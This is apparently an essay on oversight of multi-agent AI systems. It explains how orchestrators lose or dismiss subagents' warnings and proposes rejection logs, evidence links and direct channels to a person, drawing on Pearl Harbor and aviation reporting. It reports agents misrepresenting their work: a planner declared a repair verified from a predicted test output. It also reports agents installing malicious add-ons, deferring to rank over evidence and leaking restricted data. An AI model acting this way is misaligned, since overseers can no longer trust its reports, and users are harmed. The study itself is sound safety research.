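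OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation suggests how reports could go missing. The orchestrator keeps running after it starts a subagent, so it has to end its turn and wait if it needs the result. If it answers the user first and a report arrives later, it is supposed to respond with a code that produces no message, so even a correct warning in that report would not reach the user. OpenClaw delivers reports on a "best-effort" basis, and a restart loses any that are still pending. It passes on the subagent's last visible text but not the tool output behind it, so the orchestrator gets little of the evidence for what the subagent claims.

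The orchestrating model made a large difference too. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 received a safer response in 61.0% of tasks and Minimax-M2.5 in 7.0%. Perhaps GLM-5.2 was better at waiting for its subagents. The harness averages cover different models, since OpenClaw ran only GLM and Minimax models while OpenCode ran all eight. They therefore overstate or understate the software's effect.

In one run with GLM-4.7, the orchestrator asked subagent A to inspect an add-on and subagent B to install it. A began reading the files but hit a limit on model requests, and its findings never reached the orchestrator. B installed the add-on, which was malicious. The orchestrator then confirmed only that the installed files existed.

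Lost reports also make the captured authority rate harder to interpret. A harness can lose many warnings without raising the rate, because a warning that never arrives doesn't contradict anything the orchestrator has read. Minimax-M3's rate was lower in OpenClaw (48.0%) than in OpenCode (77.7%), but this may not be an improvement. The rate is best read alongside the share of tasks in which a safer response was visible.

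OpenClaw has since changed how it handles missing answers. Its later documentation, *Sub-agent announce*, describes a recovery procedure for when a subagent returns nothing useful, and an empty result now reaches the orchestrator marked "(no output)". The harness also retries some failed deliveries. TrustFork's researchers tested a July 2026 version with one later fix added for delivering finished reports, so the 20.0% may not describe current versions.

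Other harnesses also lose evidence. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied their own harness for diagnosing computer faults. The harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them. It always cut from the end, so among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%. In a separate set of runs, 98 of 554 worker agents passed on nothing, which looked the same as reporting that they had found nothing.

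When Sehgal and colleagues reintroduced the cuts in a controlled experiment, the agent found the right cause in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cuts, but it needed a median of 68 tool calls instead of 53. In another version, the cuts removed the list that named the culprit. The agent still recovered the name in all 15 runs, using tables it built itself, with a median of 76 calls. TrustFork's orchestrators had no access to the files, so they could only ask another subagent, and they had little reason to do that if they didn't know a report was missing.

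### Hiding labels, proving them and checking before acting

The researchers tried three remedies with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. In the first, the harness hides the subagents' identities by replacing each description with a neutral letter and removing the names of models, developers, families and tiers from the reports. The second confirms that each subagent runs on the model named in its label. The third blocks each change by a subagent until that subagent has made a fresh read-only inspection.

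The researchers scored each remedy on eight measures in three harnesses, making 24 comparisons per remedy. The measures include harm, unfinished work, failure to notice the risk and failure to change course after new evidence. Lower harm scores are better.

| | Comparisons that improved, of 24 | Harm in OpenCode | Harm in OpenClaw | Harm in Pi | Seconds per task in OpenCode | Seconds per task in OpenClaw | Seconds per task in Pi |
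|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 153 | 285 | 132 |
| Identities hidden | 20 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 270 | 287 | 160 |
| Identities proved | 11 | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 266 | 269 | 139 |
| Check before acting | 14 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 341 | 370 | 187 |

Hiding identities helped most consistently. The score for failing to notice the risk fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points, and the orchestrator was somewhat more willing to change course after new evidence. This fits examples in *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), where models debated with and without identity cues. Agents that saw the cues sometimes reached the right answer and then gave way to a peer, while agents that didn't see them paid more attention to the arguments. By contrast, telling a model to ignore a label did little in the tests by Khan and colleagues.

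But hiding identities did not clearly make the outcomes safer. Harm rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi and fell in OpenClaw, averaging 18.2 compared with 18.3 with no remedy. The score for giving a subagent authority because of its label fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, but it was already around 5 out of 100 for this model, so there was little room to improve. The remedy also removes useful information, since an orchestrator that sees only letters cannot tell that three agreeing subagents are copies of one model.

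Proving identities raised harm in every harness, though only by 0.2 points in OpenClaw. The researchers think the proof made the labels more credible. Proof of identity can protect an orchestrator from an impostor, but a genuine model can still have a harmful instruction in its context, as the risky subagent did in every task.

Checking before acting improved six of the eight measures in each of the OpenCode and Pi harnesses, but only two in OpenClaw, where the other six got worse. The researchers point out that orchestrators in OpenClaw often lacked a safer response to check against. Checking before acting was also the slowest remedy, and it more than doubled the time per task in OpenCode.

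The rule may be too easy to satisfy. In the published algorithm, the inspection takes place in the session of the subagent that is about to act, and any approved read-only operation counts. A risky subagent could therefore satisfy the rule by reading a file, then carry on without having to convince anyone else.

The researchers did not report the captured authority rate for any of the remedies, so it is unknown whether the remedies made Minimax-M3 more likely to act on a correct warning. They also did not test a rule that, before any files are changed, a different subagent must inspect the material and its report must reach the orchestrator.

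## What overseers lose when a middle layer dismisses a report

On December 7, 1941, an Army officer in Hawaii dismissed a correct radar report of the planes that were about to attack Pearl Harbor. He had only an operator's description of the radar screen, given by telephone, much as TrustFork's orchestrators had only their subagents' reports on the files. Official investigators later questioned people at both ends of the call, so the record shows what each knew and how little of it reached anyone more senior.

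### The call from Opana Point

Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating a mobile radar set at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu. Their shift ended at 7 a.m., but their truck to breakfast had not arrived, so they left the set on so Elliott could practice. At 7:02 they saw an echo about 136 miles to the north, the largest Lockard had ever seen on the screen. In the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Testimony of First Lt. Joseph Lockard, Signal Corps, United States Army*, Lockard said that it looked so odd he suspected a fault in the equipment. He checked, found nothing wrong and decided that it must be a flight of aircraft.

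The report almost didn't reach anyone. According to the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, Elliott wanted to send it in, but Lockard thought their work was over for the morning, and seven or eight minutes passed before they called. Nobody answered the direct line to the information center at Fort Shafter, where the soldiers who plotted radar contacts had gone to breakfast. Elliott reached the switchboard operator, Private Joseph McDonald, on the ordinary line. McDonald left his post, against regulations, to look for someone in charge. *Medal cites switchboard worker's Dec. 7 efforts* (Ohira, 2005) gives his warning as "large number of planes coming in from north 3 points east".

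The only officer McDonald could find was Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, who then spoke to Lockard. Lockard testified that he gave Tyler the flight's direction, distance and apparent size, and said it looked like an unusually large number of planes. Tyler also remembered hearing of a large number of aircraft, so the surprising part of the message reached him. Tyler replied, "Well, don't worry about it." Lockard and Elliott, both privates, argued only as far as they thought was "reasonably safe".

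The Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army* shows that Tyler, a fighter pilot, had worked at the center only once before and had very little idea of his duties. No controller was on duty, and no fighters were standing by. Nobody had told him that American bombers were due that morning. He guessed it because he had heard a radio station playing music on his way to work before 4 a.m. According to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, a friend had told him that all-night music meant bombers were flying in, since their pilots used the broadcast to find the island.

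The guess was right. National Park Service historian Daniel Martinez confirmed in an interview with the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2010) that a flight of B-17 bombers was due from California. The expected flight gave Tyler a harmless explanation for planes approaching from roughly that direction, which made the real explanation seem unnecessary.

The size of the echo fitted B-17s less well. They usually crossed the Pacific in groups of about a dozen, while the first Japanese wave had more than 180 planes, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010). But a dozen heavy bombers might also have looked exceptional to Lockard, who had mostly tracked patrols, practice flights and a passenger plane. Suppose Tyler put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, and operators would describe a dozen bombers as an unusually large flight one time in ten and an attack force that way every time. Lockard's report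 would then have raised the probability of an attack to only about 1%.

On these made-up numbers, Tyler was right to think the planes were probably American, but he should have checked, because even a 1% chance of an attack justified a telephone call. He could have asked Lockard to estimate the number of planes, then called Hickam Field, where officers were waiting for the bombers, and asked how many to expect. Tyler put Lockard's call at about 7:20, and he heard the first noise of the attack between 7:50 and 7:55. Half an hour was too short to prepare many fighters, but some gun crews might have reached their posts.

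Martinez said that the military and congressional inquiries did not find Tyler at fault. The Army had put an untrained officer alone in the center, with no instructions about whom to call. That arrangement deserves more criticism than Tyler does, because it let one man's guess stop the report from going further.

Tyler told nobody about the call before the attack, so his superiors could not weigh the report themselves. The report would still have been useful after the attack, because it showed where the planes had come from. Elliott gave the log of readings to his platoon commander when he got back to camp, and testified that anyone competent could have replotted the flight from it. But nobody outside his own camp asked him that day what he had seen. Tyler believed he had told a superior about the plots at some point in the confusion, but was not certain which one.

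Investigators could reconstruct the planes' approach in detail partly because Elliott insisted on tracking them after Tyler's reply, although Lockard wanted to switch off the set. The resulting chart became an exhibit in the congressional inquiry, according to the National Archives.

### Flagged readings and reports that bypass the chain of command

An organization can keep an improbable reading without believing it. According to Richard McPeters and other NASA scientists who worked on the satellite ozone data, their software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, but kept it. It flagged these readings because nobody had reliably measured so little ozone. This account contradicts a popular story that NASA's computers threw away the first satellite evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole because the values were too low to be real.

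In 1984 the scientists noticed a cluster of flagged values over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared these with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed ordinary amounts of ozone but later proved to be wrong. The team decided the satellite was right and submitted its results to a conference planned for August 1985. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their own ground measurements and became known as the discoverers of the ozone hole.

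Flagging the readings delayed NASA's team by some months, but deleting them would have left the team with nothing to re-examine. A flag is useful only if somebody eventually looks at the flagged items. Cross-checks can also mislead, because a second source, like the South Pole instrument, can be wrong and still look convincing when it agrees with what everyone expects.

Another approach is to let people report a danger without going through their superiors. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

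The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting program, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others write to NASA in confidence through the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read the reports, remove the names and alert whoever can fix the problem. The FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days.

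NASA cannot order an airline to do anything, so its reporting system gives reports another route without replacing the chain of command. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

The obvious objection to both practices is that people stop responding when they receive too many warnings. This also happened at Pearl Harbor. About half an hour before the air attack, an American destroyer correctly reported an encounter with a submarine. Admiral Bloch considered that this might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because there had been many such reports recently, according to a report by Navy Secretary Frank Knox that the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack reprinted. Tyler, by contrast, had too little experience of warnings to recognize a serious one.

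People who hear many false alarms become less responsive to them, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units for a month in 2013 and counted more than 2.5 million. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they examined in detail, about 89% were false. It is reasonable for a nurse to react slowly to a monitor that is usually wrong, but some of the remaining 11% are emergencies. If an orchestrator passed every subagent's doubt to a person, that person would probably start skimming and miss the true warnings.

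### What disappears between a report and a summary

Most direct observations of agents are of information being lost or distorted on its way to the final answer. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built five simulated office workflows and ran them with ten sets of models. In one workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents then pass this information through a summary, a customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer.

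In 38 of 150 runs, the email wrongly described whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. The first summary misstated the decision in 2.1% of cases, and the database entry did so in 28.7%. The decision changed most often in the database's status field, perhaps because a short label leaves little room for "one manager likes it, but the committee has not decided". In 60 of the 96 runs in which an error appeared during a handoff, the agents stopped it from reaching the customer.

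Ma and colleagues also examined 100 records from other researchers' multi-agent systems. In one, a planning agent had asked another agent to reproduce a software fault. The second agent replied that it had not yet run the test because a library still needed to be installed, but it included the output it predicted. The planner took the prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified. Anyone who read only the planner's conclusion would have thought the test had been run. The planner may have misread the reply, so this is evidence that a warning was lost, but not necessarily that the planner disbelieved it.

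The effect of a dismissed report on the person in charge is mostly inferred. None of these experiments tested whether human readers notice a missing warning, but it is hard to see how readers could do so from the summary alone.

The omissions can also mislead someone who checks the orchestrator's work carefully. Suppose that subagents send 70 unusual warnings in a month, ten of them true. The orchestrator passes on ten warnings, four of them true, and dismisses the rest. A programmer who investigates every warning that arrives will find that six of the ten are false alarms. The programmer would naturally tell the orchestrator to be stricter, unaware that it has already dismissed six true warnings.

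Wrongly dismissing a subagent's reports can make it look less reliable than it is. Suppose a subagent has answered 20 yes-or-no questions and got 18 right, which gives its answers a likelihood ratio of 9. If the orchestrator wrongly rejected two of the right answers and recorded them as errors, the record would show 16 out of 20, and the ratio would fall to 4. If the subagent then reported something with a prior probability of 10%, the orchestrator would raise that probability to only 31%, when the true record would justify 50%. The orchestrator would be more likely to dismiss that report too, and without a check it would never discover that the earlier answers were right.

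Nobody seems to have measured this spiral in agents over a series of tasks. It could not arise in a harness that starts every subagent from scratch and keeps no record. But Robinson and colleagues' vigilance harness already includes the essential step, a loss of trust based on an unchecked rating.

### When numbers or rank outweigh the evidence

If an orchestrator dismisses a true report because other agents disagree, the overseer receives the majority's mistake as an apparent consensus. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a false news story in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Seven agents searched popular outlets, where the story was widespread, and three checked specialist and academic sources, which carried the correction. All ten exchanged messages for five rounds, and a summary agent decided after each round whether the story was true.

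The summary agent ended with the wrong verdict in six of ten runs, although it had access to the experts' evidence throughout. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the majority's influence. But the seven popular sources also came with signs of authority and high engagement, so the experiment does not separate the effect of their number from that of their prestige. It also did not test a case in which the experts were in the majority.

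A companion experiment did vary the majority. A moderator had to decide whether to fix an overheating phone by limiting the processor's speed or by patching a software bug. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured the limit, while engineers who had examined diagnostic logs correctly favoured the patch. When the moderator's instructions initially favoured the patch but analysts outnumbered engineers seven to three, its final choice was the limit every time. This is the most troubling result, but it comes from only four runs.

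In another version, seven engineers faced three analysts and the moderator initially favoured the wrong remedy. In 75% of the runs, it followed the majority and switched to the right one. Huang and colleagues count both this shift and the earlier one as conformity. But a person relying on the moderator would welcome this one, so a rule that made moderators resist every majority would be a poor solution.

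In their experiment on authority, five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second recommended the correct treatment from clinical guidelines, and the third, playing a senior doctor with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. The last two were an auditor and a summarizer. The final plan was right in all ten runs when the doctor's standing wasn't mentioned. It was wrong in all ten when the instructions for the last two agents stressed the doctor's experience, even though those instructions also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

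The doctor's recommendation and the guideline evidence stayed the same, so the wording about experience almost certainly caused the change. Every run used the same clinical inputs, so it is much less clear how often the wording would have this effect in other cases. The auditor could check for allergies, dosing errors and similar dangers but could not add its own clinical reasoning, which left it in a weak position to defend the better plan.

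Ma and colleagues examined rank more closely. In their test, a reviewing agent writes the official report on a failure and can open the evidence first. A colleague tells the agent that an outside vendor caused the failure, when the real cause was internal. The reviewer blamed the vendor in 1.7% of 120 runs when the colleague was an intern, and in 20.0% when the colleague was a vice president with power over the reviewer. Reviewers also opened less of the evidence when the vice president made the claim.

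A smaller test of 48 runs examined title and power separately. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher with power over the reviewer, while the title of vice president, considered without regard to power, made no consistent difference. With so few runs, even the 25-point gap could plausibly be chance, but the results suggest that an agent's position in a system may matter more than its title.

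These reviewers accepted a false claim from above, whereas Tyler rejected a true one from below. The fall in checking connects the two cases, since a reviewer who does not open the evidence cannot discover that a junior colleague was right. Ma and colleagues list the suppression of an expert minority among their 13 risks, though not among the five they tested, and say that a workflow should keep dissent visible.

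Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, had teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents review a software specification with three planted flaws. Some teams had a visible leader, some had a hidden orchestrator that edited messages, and some had neither. In all 125 trials, the team found at least one of the three flaws, which might seem to show that a coordinating agent does little harm to error detection.

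But Fukui scored detection by keyword search, and the same search also produced hits in all 60 reviews of a clean specification. Words linked to two of the flaws appeared several times more often when the flaws were present, so the agents probably did notice those two. Fukui had also planned to test whether hidden orchestrators suppress feedback, but the perfect score left no variation to test. Every agent could also read the specification, so the team did not depend on a single agent's report.

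### A log of rejected reports

A harness could keep a list of every report it delivers and require the orchestrator to mark each one as used, rejected or unresolved, with a reason for each rejection. The harness should create the entries itself, because an orchestrator that overlooked a report will not log it. In TrustFork, some safer responses dropped out before the orchestrator had compared them with the others.

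Such a log would correct the programmer's one-sided view of the 70 warnings. The programmer wouldn't have to read all 60 rejections. If six of them are true, a random sample of 20 has a 92% chance of including at least one. The programmer could investigate those 20 and learn that the orchestrator was too strict, which checking the accepted warnings could not reveal.

None of the studies described here tested a rejection log with agents and human overseers. Huang and colleagues proposed something similar, a "Minority Report" that preserves evidence against the majority's view, but did not test it. The case for a rejection log rests mainly on logic and on precedents such as the flagged ozone readings.

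Overseers would need to read the logged reasons cautiously, since an orchestrator might write that a report "lacked evidence" when it had dismissed the report because of a label or a majority. But a reason still gives them something to check. If the orchestrator writes that the backup cannot be empty because it ran last night, someone can look at the backup.

A log also takes time to become useful. Years later, the chart from the Opana radar station helped investigators understand the Pearl Harbor attack, but it was no use as a warning on the morning of the attack.

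### Links to the original input

If each claim linked to the line, image or tool result behind it, an overseer could check a report without repeating the subagent's work. The best evidence for this comes from an auditing agent that Ma and colleagues built to find failures in the records of finished runs. They tested it on 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure. Under the full procedure, the agent had to cite the specific steps that supported each finding. For comparison, they gave the same model a simple request for a written audit.

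| | Full procedure with required citations | Simple written audit |
|---|---|---|
| Known failures found | 44 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Findings whose citations led to real steps | 80 of 81 | 42 of 87 |

Requiring citations barely changed what the model found but made the findings much easier to verify. The result depended partly on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did almost as well with the full procedure, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18 of the 44 failures. A working citation can still point to a step that does not support the claim, so Ma and colleagues assessed that separately.

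The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs that had no known failure. Some were probably real problems that the researchers had not planted, but a person would still have to sort through the reports.

Ma and colleagues also tried requiring evidence before a decision instead of afterwards. In the incident workflow, they added an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer's conclusion could enter the official record. In 20 new runs, all the reports were complete and none falsely blamed the vendor. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the retest used only one model setup, and four of the ten setups in the original experiment had never made this mistake. The result means little unless the retest used one of the other six.

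The harness should generate the links, because a subagent can fabricate its evidence, as the email agent did. The harness also needs to save a copy of anything that might change, such as a web page.

Links make a report easier to defend only if somebody reads the report. If the orchestrator leaves the claim out of its summary, the link is lost too, so links work best with a log.

### A direct route to a person

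At 7:20 on the morning of the attack, a telephone line from the radar station to a more senior officer might have helped, though a chart or a log would not have. The equivalent for agents is a channel that lets a subagent warn a person without the orchestrator's permission. The warning can then arrive before the orchestrator acts on its own judgment.

Agents may not use a channel even when they have one. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, a specialist agent could ask what information a requester was allowed to see. It never asked in 90 runs, and in 70 of them restricted information reached an unauthorized person. That channel was for questions between agents, and an agent might treat an emergency channel differently. But the result suggests that developers should specify when a subagent must use the emergency channel, and test whether it does.

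The volume of warnings is the more serious difficulty. The subagent with the 1% false-alarm rate in the password example would send a person 11 or 12 reports for each live password, which might be acceptable for a small project but impossible for a large one. Huber's coding agent, which in effect already had a direct route, reported its imaginary prompt injection straight to him, and he put other work aside to investigate. An attacker could also use a hostile web page to make a subagent send its owner a false alarm or a malicious link through this channel.

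NASA's analysts handle the volume of aviation reports by reading them before alerting anyone. A harness could similarly have a separate agent sort the warnings, but that agent would be another middle layer and could dismiss a true report for the same reasons the orchestrator might. It would at least need access to the original input and its own log.

A narrower rule seems more practical. A subagent could contact a person directly only when it has evidence of serious harm that would be hard to undo, and the orchestrator has either rejected the warning or is about to act before checking it. The harness could pause the action the warning concerns until someone replies, while the rest of the work continues. Less urgent disagreements could go into the log, since a delay of a day or two would matter less for them.
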